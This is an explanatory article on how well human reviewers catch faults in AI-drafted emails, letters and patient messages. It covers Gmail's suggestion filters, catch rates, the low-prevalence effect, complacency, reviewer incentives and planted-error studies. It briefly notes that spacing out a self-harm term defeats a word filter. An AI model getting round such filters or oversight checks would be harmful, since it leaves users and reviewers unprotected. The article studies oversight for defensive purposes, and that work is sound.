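# Human review of AI-drafted text as a safety check: when reviewers catch problems and when they miss them

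## What it means to use a human reviewer as a safety check

In human review of AI-drafted text, a person accepts, edits or rejects what a language model has written before it goes to anyone else. Google's January 2026 announcement of new Gmail features, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, describes an ordinary case. A user is planning a family gathering, and their aunt emails to ask if she should bring cake instead of pie. Gmail drafts a reply in the user's style. The user changes a word or two, or nothing, and sends it.

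People now use AI to draft court filings, official letters and messages to patients, then review the drafts before using them. The makers of the tools, their customers and some regulators treat this review as protection against false, harmful or offensive text.

A *draft* is any text the AI proposes, from one suggested word to a whole document. The *reviewer* is the person who can accept, edit or reject it, even if that person wouldn't call this checking. A *fault* is anything in the draft that should not go out: a false statement, a harmful omission, a stereotype, a phrase that is wrong for the occasion, or a view the writer does not hold. In November Google (2026) extended its tool for drafting complete emails to every adult user of Workspace, its software for offices and schools, and left it on by default, so a great many people have become reviewers without choosing to.

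### Review as a duty and review as a by-product

Some people review drafts because it is their assigned task. A hospital might instruct a nurse to compare every drafted message with the patient's chart, give her time to do it, and hold her responsible for any errors she misses. A Gmail user replying to his aunt has no such instruction and judges the draft only as part of answering her. He will probably notice and change a bad draft, so some errors are removed even though nobody set up a procedure to remove them. This kind of review, a by-product of using the tool, acts as an *implicit filter*.

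An implicit filter takes no extra effort, and the user knows the aunt, the party and his own opinions, which no outside checker does. But he is checking whether the text is acceptable to him, and acceptable text can still be wrong. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, participants readily took suggestions that they only loosely agreed with. One explained that they "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". Others thought of a suggestion as a template that they could fix later, which seemed to make them more willing to accept it, and some praised how a sentence was built regardless of the opinion in it. These are participants' own accounts of their reasons, so they don't give a rate, but they suggest that people often accept text because they have no objection to it.

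The size of the draft also affects how much people write and how much they review. Of the two older Gmail features, *Smart Reply* offers short answers and *Smart Compose* offers sentence endings. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) summarises an experiment by Fu and colleagues that compared suggested sentences with suggested whole emails. People became editors and finished faster when given whole emails, but they felt more agency and wrote more original content when given sentences. So a product that moves from phrases to complete messages also moves its users towards reviewing, even if nobody has assigned them that job.

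Designers sometimes list the user's choice to accept or reject AI output among their safety measures. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022) describes a tool that gave supporters feedback on their replies to people seeking support. Its safety measures included the supporter's ability to accept or reject the feedback and an automatic filter for phrases about suicide and self-harm. Even so, 2.88% of 1,939 requests for feedback led to flags for inappropriate or unsafe content. The paper describes cases including an insulting piece of feedback ("It's a bad face") and a post that spelled a self-harm term with spaces between the letters, which is enough to defeat that kind of filter. Human choice was one of several safeguards in this tool, so it had a smaller role than it has in systems with no other safeguard between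 the model and the recipient.

### What Google kept off the screen

Google's own early practice is instructive, because it had the implicit filter from the start and did not trust it with everything.

Smart Reply arrived in the Inbox email app in November 2015. It showed three short answers under an incoming message, and the user could tap one, edit it and send it. According to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), an early prototype tended to answer "I love you" to seemingly anything. The engineers had trained the model to produce likely replies, and "I love you" is extremely common in email, along with "Thanks" and "Sounds good". When the model was unsure, it tended to choose a common reply. The engineers fixed this without banning the phrase. They normalised the score, roughly by dividing the probability of a reply given the particular message by the probability of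 that reply in general, so that a reply gained nothing from being common.

Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) point out in *Smart Reply* that even a frequent reply from real email may be unfit to suggest because it is ungrammatical ("your the best!"), too familiar ("thanks hon!") or rude ("Leave me alone"). Removing bad words from the vocabulary would not have been enough, since people can be offensive without them. So the neural network could only rank replies from a prepared set, not write its own. To build the set, the team collected a few million of the most frequent anonymised sentences and grouped them by intent, starting from about 100 groups with a handful of hand-picked examples in each. Human raters then checked that the top sentences in each group belonged there.

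A second network controlled whether the user saw any suggestions. It withheld them where a short reply would be out of place, such as after an open-ended question or on a sensitive topic, and allowed them for about 11% of messages. The model's suggestions were heavily skewed towards agreement, so if the top two included a yes and none of the top three was a no, the system replaced the third with a no to give the user a real choice.

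All this effort went into suggestions that anyone could ignore. Kannan and colleagues wrote that the cost of showing an unused suggestion is "quite low", and took that as a reason to show slightly too many. But they were talking about useless suggestions, such as those that might appear under a newsletter, and plainly did not think the same of offensive ones.

The problem came up again in 2018 with Smart Compose, which finishes sentences as the user types. Its suggestions were too open-ended for a fixed list. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that when a user typed "I am meeting an investor next week" in testing, the model suggested a follow-up question about meeting "him". When the user typed "nurse" instead of "investor", the model used "her". The team removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. The system could also drop offensive words while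 assembling candidate suggestions, before the user saw any of them.

In *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, a November 2018 Reuters story published by Global News, Gmail product manager Paul Lambert said that the team had tried several workarounds, but none was both unbiased and worthwhile. The ban on gendered pronouns affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have made a suggestion, and Google applied it to Smart Reply as well. The company's predictive tools already blocked expletives, racial slurs and mentions of tragic events. Google told Mashable that the pronoun rule was in place when Smart Compose launched that May, so it was not a response to public complaints. Lambert explained that some mistakes are worse than others and that gender is a big thing to get wrong. Google feared offending users, who can take offence at a suggestion even if they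 never accept it.

### Harm on sight and harm on sending

*I Can't Reply with That* (Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a bad suggestion can do harm both when the user sees it and when the user sends it and somebody else reads it. Rejecting the suggestion prevents only the second harm. One interviewee gave the example of an email with news of a death, for which the system suggests the reply "that's great news". A bereaved person who declines that suggestion has still read it. Preventing the first harm requires restricting what the system displays, as Google did.

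Even the chance to check a message before sending it protects users only if they know which action sends it. Some interviewees believed that clicking a suggested email reply would send it immediately. The click usually just opens an editable message, but Robertson and colleagues note that instant-messaging apps do send the reply on the first tap, which leaves the user no chance to reconsider.

The interviews covered 15 employees of a large North American technology company. They complained of cheerful answers to sad messages, refusals so short they seemed cold, replies too casual for a boss, and guesses at someone's gender. They disagreed about how much control users have. One said that users can always change the text, while another said that many people just go with the default. Both are surely right, so we need to measure how often users change the text.

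For the second half of the study, the researchers created 132 short email-and-reply pairs covering seven categories of problem. Most of the replies came from suggestions that a large email provider used in 2019, a little over half of them word for word. Each pair appeared with six different senders (supervisor, coworker, mentor, friend, parent, sibling), and with and without a greeting and closing. Six people judged each version, for a total of 9,504 ratings from 259 judges. They rated how appropriate, professional, polite, positive and sufficient the reply was, said whether they would send it as is, and could suggest improvements.

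Judges objected most to replies whose emotion didn't fit the incoming email. They found "That's too bad", sent to someone who had just had a clean bill of health, less appropriate than plain rudeness. They were a little more careful with superiors, and would have sent 35.6% of replies unchanged to a supervisor, compared with 39.6% to a parent. A greeting and closing in the incoming email made almost no difference. Judges rewrote the reply in 70.2% of tasks, and in those rewrites they were seven times as likely to add words as to remove them.

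The researchers chose the replies for being potentially problematic but had no answer key, so the results don't establish that more than a third of bad replies would have slipped through. Whether a gushing "You are fantastic!" suits a routine email, for example, is a matter of taste. A professional editor who sorted the pairs independently agreed with the intended categories 71% of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that people asked to assess replies may well be more sensitive to problems than people getting through their inbox, which would bias the result in the opposite direction.

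Replies that guessed someone's gender got fairly good ratings, and judges were relatively willing to send them. Yet when judges explained their edits, more than 80 of the explanations objected to the guess, with one judge asking how the writer could know that it was a "she". Some people notice such a fault once they are asked to improve the text, but Gmail users aren't asked to do that.

### What it takes to see a fault

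A reviewer can spot an insult just by reading the draft and knowing who will receive it. Most of the problems Robertson's judges objected to were of this kind, and the judges could compare the draft with the incoming email.

A reviewer can't catch a wrong dose by rereading alone, because "Take 50 mg" reads exactly as well as "Take 5 mg". The draft's *fluency* (how easily it reads, whether or not it is true) doesn't help to tell them apart. The reviewer needs an *independent source*, meaning something other than the draft to check it against, such as the patient's chart, a recording, the text of a cited case, or memory.

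Checking each sentence of a draft for accuracy doesn't reveal a missing warning. If a hospital letter should tell the patient not to drive but doesn't, every sentence in it may still be true, and a reviewer who compares each one with the chart will approve it. To catch the omission, she has to start with her own idea of what the letter should contain.

A slant may not be visible in any single text. "Him" might be the right pronoun for a particular investor, and the stereotype appears only when someone compares it with the pronoun suggested for a nurse. The same is true of cheerfulness. Robertson and colleagues examined 8.3 million reply suggestions shown to Outlook users in 2019 and found that they were shorter and more positive than the pool of replies the system drew them from. Only one of the 15 interviewees had remarked on how positive the suggestions were, and that person didn't mind.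 The suggestions users clicked were more positive still, though by a smaller margin, so users' choices strengthened a bias that a filter would have reduced. It is debatable whether this bias is a fault. Jeff Hancock, a communication researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020), thought that even so simple a bias has implications at Google's scale, but allowed that it might be what people would have said anyway, a question that reading emails one at a time can't settle.

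Which errors a reviewer can catch just by reading the draft depends partly on the reviewer. A pharmacist may spot the 50 mg error at a glance because she knows the correct dose without looking it up.

### Catch rates and the pull of the draft

Suppose software drafts 100 letters for a clinic, and ten contain a wrong dose. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty drafts whose fault the reviewer removes. If she corrects seven of the ten, the catch rate is 70%. An *escaped fault* is one that remains after review, like the wrong doses in the other three letters. A *false rejection* is the removal or worsening of something sound, such as changing a dose that was right. False rejections have to be counted too, because a reviewer who deleted every dose would have a perfect catch rate. At any given catch rate, the number of escaped faults also depends on how many faulty drafts come in.

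Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which drafts were faulty, which nobody knows in everyday use. Researchers therefore use *planted errors*, known faults that they put into drafts themselves. Usage figures can't replace planted errors. Munis (2026), in *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*, reports internal Google data showing that 70% of enterprise users of the "Help Me Write" tool took its suggestion. The drafts may have been good, or the users may not have checked them carefully. Refusals are also hard to interpret, since a user may turn down a sound draft for its tone. Smart Reply users pick at most one of three suggestions, so at least two go unused every time, whether or not they are faulty.

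Two tendencies can lower the catch rate of even a competent, well-meaning reviewer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. For example, a reviewer sees 5 mg in the chart and 50 mg in the draft, and assumes that the software must have a newer prescription. *Anchoring* is being pulled towards the content or wording of a draft seen before forming one's own view. For example, a manager who would have called an employee's year "adequate" reads "outstanding" in the draft and settles on "very good".

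Anchoring can occur even when there is no contrary evidence to ignore, which makes it hard for anyone, including the reviewer, to detect. A participant in *Reactive Writers* described suggestions "that I do agree with, but I hadn't actually thought of" while writing. The tool may have reminded this person of an opinion they already held or given them a new one, and the finished text would look the same either way.

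## What theory predicts about how often a reviewer catches a fault

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a formula for how often faults escape review. Let *p* be the probability that a draft is faulty, *e* the reviewer's effort, and *q(e)* her catch rate at that effort. Effort runs from 0, where she sends whatever the AI wrote, to 1, where she catches everything. A fault escapes only if the AI makes it and the reviewer misses it, so the share of texts with an escaped fault is *p*(1 − *q(e)*). Yin and colleagues mainly had data labelling in mind, where people correct labels that an AI has suggested, but the formula also applies to letters.

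Suppose a clinic's software drafts 1,000 letters and 5% of them, or 50, are faulty. A reviewer who catches 60% of faulty letters corrects 30, and 20 go out uncorrected. The clinic then buys better software, which gets only 1% of letters wrong. Because the reviewer now seldom finds a fault, she reads less carefully and catches only 30% of faulty letters. She corrects three of the ten, and seven go out uncorrected. Patients are still better off, even though her catch rate has halved. But if the software leads the clinic to send five times as many letters, 35 faulty ones go out at the same rates, compared with the original 20.

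The numbers are illustrative and rest on several simplifying assumptions. Each draft has at most one fault, and all faults do equal harm. The reviewer corrects every fault she notices and never rejects or spoils a sound letter. She is also as careful with 5,000 letters as with 1,000, which is the least realistic assumption.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on institutions such as patent offices and courts that face a growing number of AI-assisted submissions, predicts that the catch rate drops when the texts need more total review time than reviewers have, because either some texts go unread or all of them get a quicker look. Naito offers this as a hypothesis and has not calibrated it, but cites evidence from patent examination. When a promotion cut the hours that examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less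 valid on average.

An institution also sees only the faults its reviewers catch. In the clinic, the better software cuts corrections from 30 to three, but missed faults fall only from 20 to seven. A manager who counts corrections will think faults have almost disappeared.

At a constant volume, a big enough improvement in the drafts always reduces the number of faults that escape. With ten faulty letters in a thousand, even a reviewer who stopped reading would let only ten faults through, compared with 20 before. A smaller improvement can let more through. If the software had cut the fault rate only from 5% to 3%, and the catch rate had still fallen to 30%, 21 faults would have escaped. So a lot depends on whether *q* falls when *p* does, and by how much.

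### Why rarer faults may be easier to miss

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, gives one reason to expect the catch rate to fall. It separates a reviewer's *sensitivity* (how well she can tell faulty drafts from sound ones) from her *threshold* (how suspicious she has to be before she objects). Two equally sensitive reviewers can have very different catch rates because one objects more readily, but that reviewer will also reject more sound drafts.

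Suppose 80% of wrong doses and 4% of right ones look odd to a reviewer. If 50 letters in 1,000 have a wrong dose, 40 wrong doses and 38 right ones will look odd to her, so checking the chart will reveal an error about half the time. If only ten letters have a wrong dose, eight wrong doses and about 40 right ones will look odd, and checking will reveal an error only about one time in six. She is just as good at telling wrong doses from right ones, but after many checks that find no error, she may reasonably stop checking doses that look only slightly odd. She will then catch a smaller share of the wrong doses.

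Research on airport baggage screening fits this account. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people become less willing to report a target as targets get rarer. They find a smaller share of the targets, raise fewer false alarms, and are quicker to declare a bag clear.

In the best-known experiment, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), participants searched pictures somewhat like those baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues thought that people stop searching sooner and sooner as they keep correctly answering "nothing there".

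Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many people who miss rare targets have seen them but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit, and gave half the participants a key for reversing their last answer. Participants without the key missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. For those with the key, misses rose from 4% to 10%, which was not statistically significant. Such slips may matter in a messaging app that sends a suggested reply on the first tap. Fleck and Mitroff argued that they should matter much less for radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image and so have plenty of time to press the right key.

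Radiologists, too, miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough for cancer to remain rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station. Wolfe told the station that the difference between the two rates is what matters, and that the 30% doesn't measure how well the hospital's radiologists normally perform. Some of the difference may have causes other than rarity, since everyone in the session knew that the cases were a test.

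The overall fault rate can be misleading if some kinds of fault are much rarer than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from Airport Scanner, a game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who corrects the tone of every tenth letter gets regular practice with tone but may see an invented allergy only once a year.

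*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews three explanations for these misses. People may stop searching too early, demand more evidence before they call something a target, or fail to direct their attention towards things that look like the rare target. Haste alone doesn't explain the problem, because it persisted when researchers imposed a delay before people could answer, and when an eye tracker showed people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at yet.

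Time spent reviewing probably matters too. Vigilance research finds that people watching for occasional signals, such as a blip on a radar screen, get worse as the watch goes on. A reviewer may therefore check her hundredth letter of the day less well than her first, even if *p* hasn't changed. But as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A draft stays on the screen too, so a reviewer whose mind wanders for a second can go back.

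A radar operator has to find the blip unaided, but a reviewer already has the AI's answer in front of her. This can lead to *complacency*, watching a machine less closely because it has usually been right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed evidence from aviation, medicine and process control, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) summarises their conclusions. People who over-rely on automation make errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them, and errors of commission, where they follow its wrong advice. Trained experts make these errors too, and standard interventions don't eliminate them. Approving a letter that lacks the driving warning would be an error of omission, and approving the 50 mg dose would be an error of commission.

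Reviewers can sensibly check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one. Complacency is a problem when they check less often than the machine's record justifies.

### Whether the effect carries over to text

Visual search is only an analogy for reading. Someone looking for a T among Ls knows what a T looks like, but someone checking a letter for a wrong dose doesn't know in advance what the error will look like. The idea most likely to apply to reading is that people search less hard for things they don't expect to find.

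The closest test on text used email. In an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, as described by the security company Kaspersky, 33 students each received 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% had malicious attachments, depending on the participant. The rarer the attacks, the worse people were at spotting them. But the sample was small and included only students, and each participant in the 1% condition saw only about three attacks, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

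In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd ran two experiments with 122 children aged four to seven. Before accepting a new claim on a different subject, children who had heard false statements looked at more evidence than those who had heard only true ones, and the higher the share of falsehoods, the more they checked. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* proposes that adults' readiness to believe what they read may likewise be a reasonable adaptation to places where most information is accurate. If so, reviewers who see good AI drafts would learn to trust the next one, usually correctly.

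Some evidence on text points the other way. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, a study of Danish readers, found that the kinds of error most common in their peers' writing were noticed least. The paper suggests that an error becomes less striking when people see it every day, though some of the common errors may also have been harder to notice because they sound the same as the correct form. The two results are compatible, because frequent faults can make a reviewer more alert in general while one particular fault, such as a stock phrase that a model puts into every letter, comes to look normal.

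Judgements of taste might also behave differently from searches for a definite target. Psychologists have found that people sometimes widen a category as clear examples of it become scarce, which they call prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer who no longer sees rude drafts might start objecting to brisk ones, but a wider idea of rudeness probably wouldn't help them find a wrong dose. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts concept change with the rare-target effect, in which people usually report fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare.

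### What a check is worth to the reviewer

A reviewer who can find a fault may still decide that looking for it isn't worth the effort. Suppose a fraction *p* of drafts are faulty, a check catches a fault with probability *q*, and the reviewer earns a bonus *B* for each fault she catches. A check then earns her *p*·*q*·*B* on average, so if it takes time and effort worth *c* to her, checking pays only if *p*·*q*·*B* ≥ *c*. For example, suppose her time and effort are worth $1 per check and a check catches half of all faults. If 10% of drafts are faulty, one check in 20 catches a fault, so the bonus has to be at least $20. If 1% are faulty, one check in 200 does, so the bonus has to be at least $200.

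This need not be expensive for the clinic, because $200 for every 200 checks is still $1 a letter. But the clinic would have to know which corrections fixed a real fault, and a reviewer paid $200 per correction has a strong reason to report faults that aren't there.

Employers more often pay according to whether the finished work is right, and most of it would have been right without review. To make the same $1 check worthwhile when 1% of drafts are faulty, the clinic would have to pay $200 for every correct letter. A reviewer who checks would then get 99.5% of letters right and earn an average of $199 a letter, while one who never checks would get 99% right and earn $198. When 10% of drafts are faulty, these averages are $19 and $18. The clinic therefore pays about ten times as much at the lower fault rate for the same dollar's worth of effort, because nearly all the money is for letters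 the AI got right.

The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described this problem in 2025 and named it the human–AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that a company might rationally delay using an advanced AI, trust it completely and accept the occasional failure, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. They also see an advantage in AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others. A reviewer who knows its weak spots can check only drafts with a high *p*. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon adds that anything that makes inspection quicker or easier will help. If a link to the right line of the chart cut the cost of a check from $1 to ten cents, the $200 bonus would shrink to $20.

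Yin and colleagues prove a more general version. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to maintain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More sophisticated rules, such as a prize for unusually high accuracy over a whole batch, might slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. The result also applies to random spot checks and to comparing one reviewer's answers with another's.

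The result depends heavily on the proof's assumption that payments are never negative. If the clinic could fine a reviewer $200 for each wrong letter, it could secure the same $1 check with a modest basic wage. Few employees would accept such a contract, but professional liability works a little like this. A lawyer who files an invented citation may have to pay a penalty. For the penalty to motivate checking, it has to be larger when faults are rarer, and the lawyer has to believe that somebody will notice.

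Yin and colleagues propose a remedy called *sentinel auditing*. The employer makes the AI introduce deliberate errors into a small, random share of tasks and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. Her incentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however rarely the AI errs by itself. In their simplest example, where full effort costs half a unit, her effort equals the share of planted errors multiplied by the bonus. With one planted error in every 20 drafts and a bonus of ten units, her effort is 0.5, and she also catches half of the errors the AI makes by itself, whether they occur in 5% of drafts or 0.1%.

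This works only if the employer knows the right answer to every planted error and the reviewer can't recognise one without doing the check. Planted errors that don't look like real ones could teach her to find only the planted kind. Similarly, Becker and colleagues found that adding extra targets to a visual search helped people find real targets only when the two looked alike. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme in simulations, using survey and protein data and an assumed relation between effort and accuracy, so they didn't observe how real reviewers respond.

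Money may not be enough in any case. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found in experiments that rewards made people better at finding rare targets, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. People also have reasons to check besides pay. A Gmail user replying to his aunt earns no bonus, but he will have to explain a strange message. So his *B* is fairly large for anything she would notice and small for harm to someone he'll never hear from.

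### When the reviewer overrates the AI

All of this assumes that the reviewer knows how good the AI is. Qi and Wang study a reviewer who doesn't. In their model, the AI fails at a task with probability exp(−α*s*), where *s* is the AI's scale and α is how effectively scale improves success at this kind of task. A worker who spends time *t* on review fails to correct a bad output with probability exp(−*t*). The task fails only if the AI fails and the worker doesn't correct it, so the probability of failure is again *p*(1 − *q*). Each task also takes a fixed set-up time. The worker has limited hours, so spending longer on each review means doing fewer tasks, and she chooses *t* to maximize the number of successes.

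If setting up a task takes one unit of time and the worker has 100 units, the equations give about 47 tasks and 32 successes without AI. With an AI that gets half the tasks right, she does best by not reviewing its work. She finishes 100 tasks, and 50 succeed. If she believes the AI gets half the tasks right but it actually gets 26% right, she again skips the review and finishes 100 tasks, but only 26 succeed, fewer than if she had worked alone.

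When a worker overrates the AI badly enough, a larger model can make the joint result worse over some range, because she reduces her effort faster than the model improves. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. If her beliefs are accurate, the number of successes never falls as the AI gets better. If she underrates the AI, the number still rises, but more slowly.

A policy that produces more successes can also let more faults escape. In the example where the worker judged the AI correctly, failures rose from 15 to 50. The policy still counts as the best one because Qi and Wang assign a failed task a value of zero to the worker. A letter with a wrong dose has a value well below zero, and a clinic would have to subtract the harm before it could tell whether skipping the review was a good idea.

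Qi and Wang give good reasons why experience might not correct a reviewer's beliefs about an AI, even though it eventually should. An AI that is excellent at summaries may be poor at doses, and new models appear before people have learned how reliable the old ones are. Feedback is also patchy, so a reviewer may never hear about the faults she let through, and an AI whose mistakes she can't see will seem faultless to her.

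### Adding an automatic filter

A clinic might put an automatic filter in front of the reviewer. Suppose the filter misses 20% of faults, or ten of the original 50, and the reviewer misses 40%. If their misses are *independent*, meaning that the faults that get past the filter are no harder for the reviewer than the others, we can multiply the two rates, and together they miss 8%, or four faults. Otherwise, we have to replace the 40% with her miss rate on the ten faults the filter missed. That rate could be anywhere from 0%, in which case no fault escapes, to 100%, in which case her review adds nothing.

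Whether a reviewer is likely to catch a fault that a filter missed depends on how the two checks work. The self-harm term with spaces between its letters defeated a word filter, but a person can read it at once. A plausible wrong dose in a well-written sentence could easily get past both.

The filter also makes faults rarer among the letters the reviewer sees. After it removes 40 of the 50 faulty letters, ten remain among 960, a fault rate of about 1%. If this lower rate reduces her catch rate from 60% to 30%, as in the first example, seven faults escape instead of four. The filter is still well worth having, but the clinic has less protection than the multiplication suggested.

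In visual search, repeated checks often miss the same target. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which people saw the same displays twice. In one type of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if misses were random. In another type, double misses were no more common than expected by chance. A second person might do better than the same person looking again, but Becker and colleagues found conflicting results on whether having two people search reduces misses of rare targets.

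Checks can also fail together because they rely on the same information. If a hospital record lists the wrong allergy, the AI will copy it into the letter, and a reviewer who compares the letter with the record will find no mismatch. More generally, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that the benefit of an AI's advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. Treating overlapping evidence as if it were separate is called *correlation neglect*.

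Alex Moehring of Purdue University and his collaborators observed this in a study of hundreds of radiologists, which Wharton describes. On average, those who could see an AI's predictions did about as well as those who couldn't, even though the AI alone outperformed roughly three quarters of the radiologists. They gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, the opposite of complacency, and didn't account for how often they and the AI were using the same information. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI can sometimes help more if it uses information the person doesn't have. For the clinic, this might mean choosing a crude filter that checks every dose against the pharmacy's records over a more accurate one that uses the same notes as the AI that wrote the letter.

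## Experiments with errors planted in drafts

Hospital studies of AI note-taking software look at how much time it saves and how much it reduces the burden on doctors. *From authoring to editing*, a paper about training doctors to use such software, points out that these studies don't record whether doctors catch the software's errors.

Experiments with planted errors can measure how often reviewers catch problems. If some of the drafts are sound, researchers can also see how often reviewers make them worse. They can also give every reviewer drafts with the same errors and vary one thing, such as how much work a correction takes.

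### Doctors answering patients' messages

Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors planted in AI-drafted replies to patients, and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending." Four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

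Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four faults. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine. Another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acid builds up in the blood.

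A doctor who knows the medicine can see the typo. The vaccination advice reads well, so only someone who knows the current guidance will object to it. In the cases of the clot and the sick child, the doctor has to work out from the patient's message what might be wrong while looking at a draft that already gives an answer.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each fault, and only five flagged the child's case. On average, a doctor missed about two thirds of the four faulty drafts, though one doctor caught all four.

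Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since at least 13 missed each fault, at least four doctors per draft must have edited the text but left the fault in. Anyone who later saw the edits in the records might assume the doctor had checked the message.

In a survey after the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, 75% thought them safe to use, and 95% found them helpful. It was reasonable to find them helpful, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. The belief that they were safe was less justified, because 19 of the 20 doctors had just sent at least one message with an error in it.

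Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have relaxed because most drafts were fine. This fits the theory of complacency, but the experiment doesn't test it, because every doctor saw the same share of faulty drafts. Faults also weren't rare, since more than one draft in five was faulty. If people become careless when faults are rare, the same doctors would do worse in a clinic where one draft in 100 was dangerous.

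The experiment also had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies. Some of the 15 who missed the child's ketoacidosis might have missed it without any draft.

An earlier study, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), did ask doctors to write replies unaided. The researchers used GPT-4 to create 100 scenarios in which a cancer patient asks about a symptom, and an oncologist edited them for realism. Six radiation oncologists in Boston first answered such messages on their own, then edited replies drafted by GPT-4 until they considered them fit to send. Each handled 26 cases in each stage.

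The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160, so the doctors cut very little from the drafts. Two other physicians sorted the content into ten categories, such as education or an instruction to come in. Measured by these categories, the edited replies differed significantly from the doctors' own replies, but not significantly from the drafts.

Doctors also agreed more on content when they used drafts. Their average Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.10 when they wrote unaided and 0.52 with drafts. Two people who start from the same text will tend to agree whether or not the text is right, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy.

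The anchoring matters because the drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, and more likely to offer education and advice on self-care. The doctors judged that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and death in one (0.6%). Most of these risks came from misjudging or miscommunicating how urgent the problem was, as with the clot and the sick child in Biro's experiment.

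The 7.1% describes drafts before editing, so it doesn't measure how often doctors missed errors. Because GPT-4 made these errors itself and the doctors who edited the drafts also judged how dangerous they were, there was no separate answer key for calculating a catch rate. The study is still stronger evidence than Biro's that doctors adopt a draft's medical judgement along with its wording, because it includes, for comparison, replies that doctors wrote without a draft.

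### When an objection costs effort

Simpler tasks allow far larger samples. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people online to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and the participant had to decide whether the statement was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves, which let them choose every error.

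Participants saw ten tables, each with a statement. The first three statements were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Scores came from the other seven statements, four of which were wrong. Half the participants only had to mark a statement as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct value.

People who had to type in the value made fewer corrections. They let more wrong statements through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, but no worse at telling correct statements from wrong ones. Someone reviewing a letter nearly always faces similar extra work, because objecting to a sentence usually means writing a better one.

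A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong statements and were less accurate, though the sceptics rejected more correct statements. Beck and colleagues couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain why they did better.

The sceptics' advantage in accuracy may also depend on how many statements were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of wrong statements and rejects 25% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 20%. If 400 of 700 statements are wrong, the same proportion as in the experiment, the sceptic judges 505 correctly and the enthusiast 480. If only seven are wrong, the sceptic judges about 525 correctly and the enthusiast about 559. The sceptic still misses fewer errors, which matters more than overall accuracy if a false rejection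 leads only to a second look.

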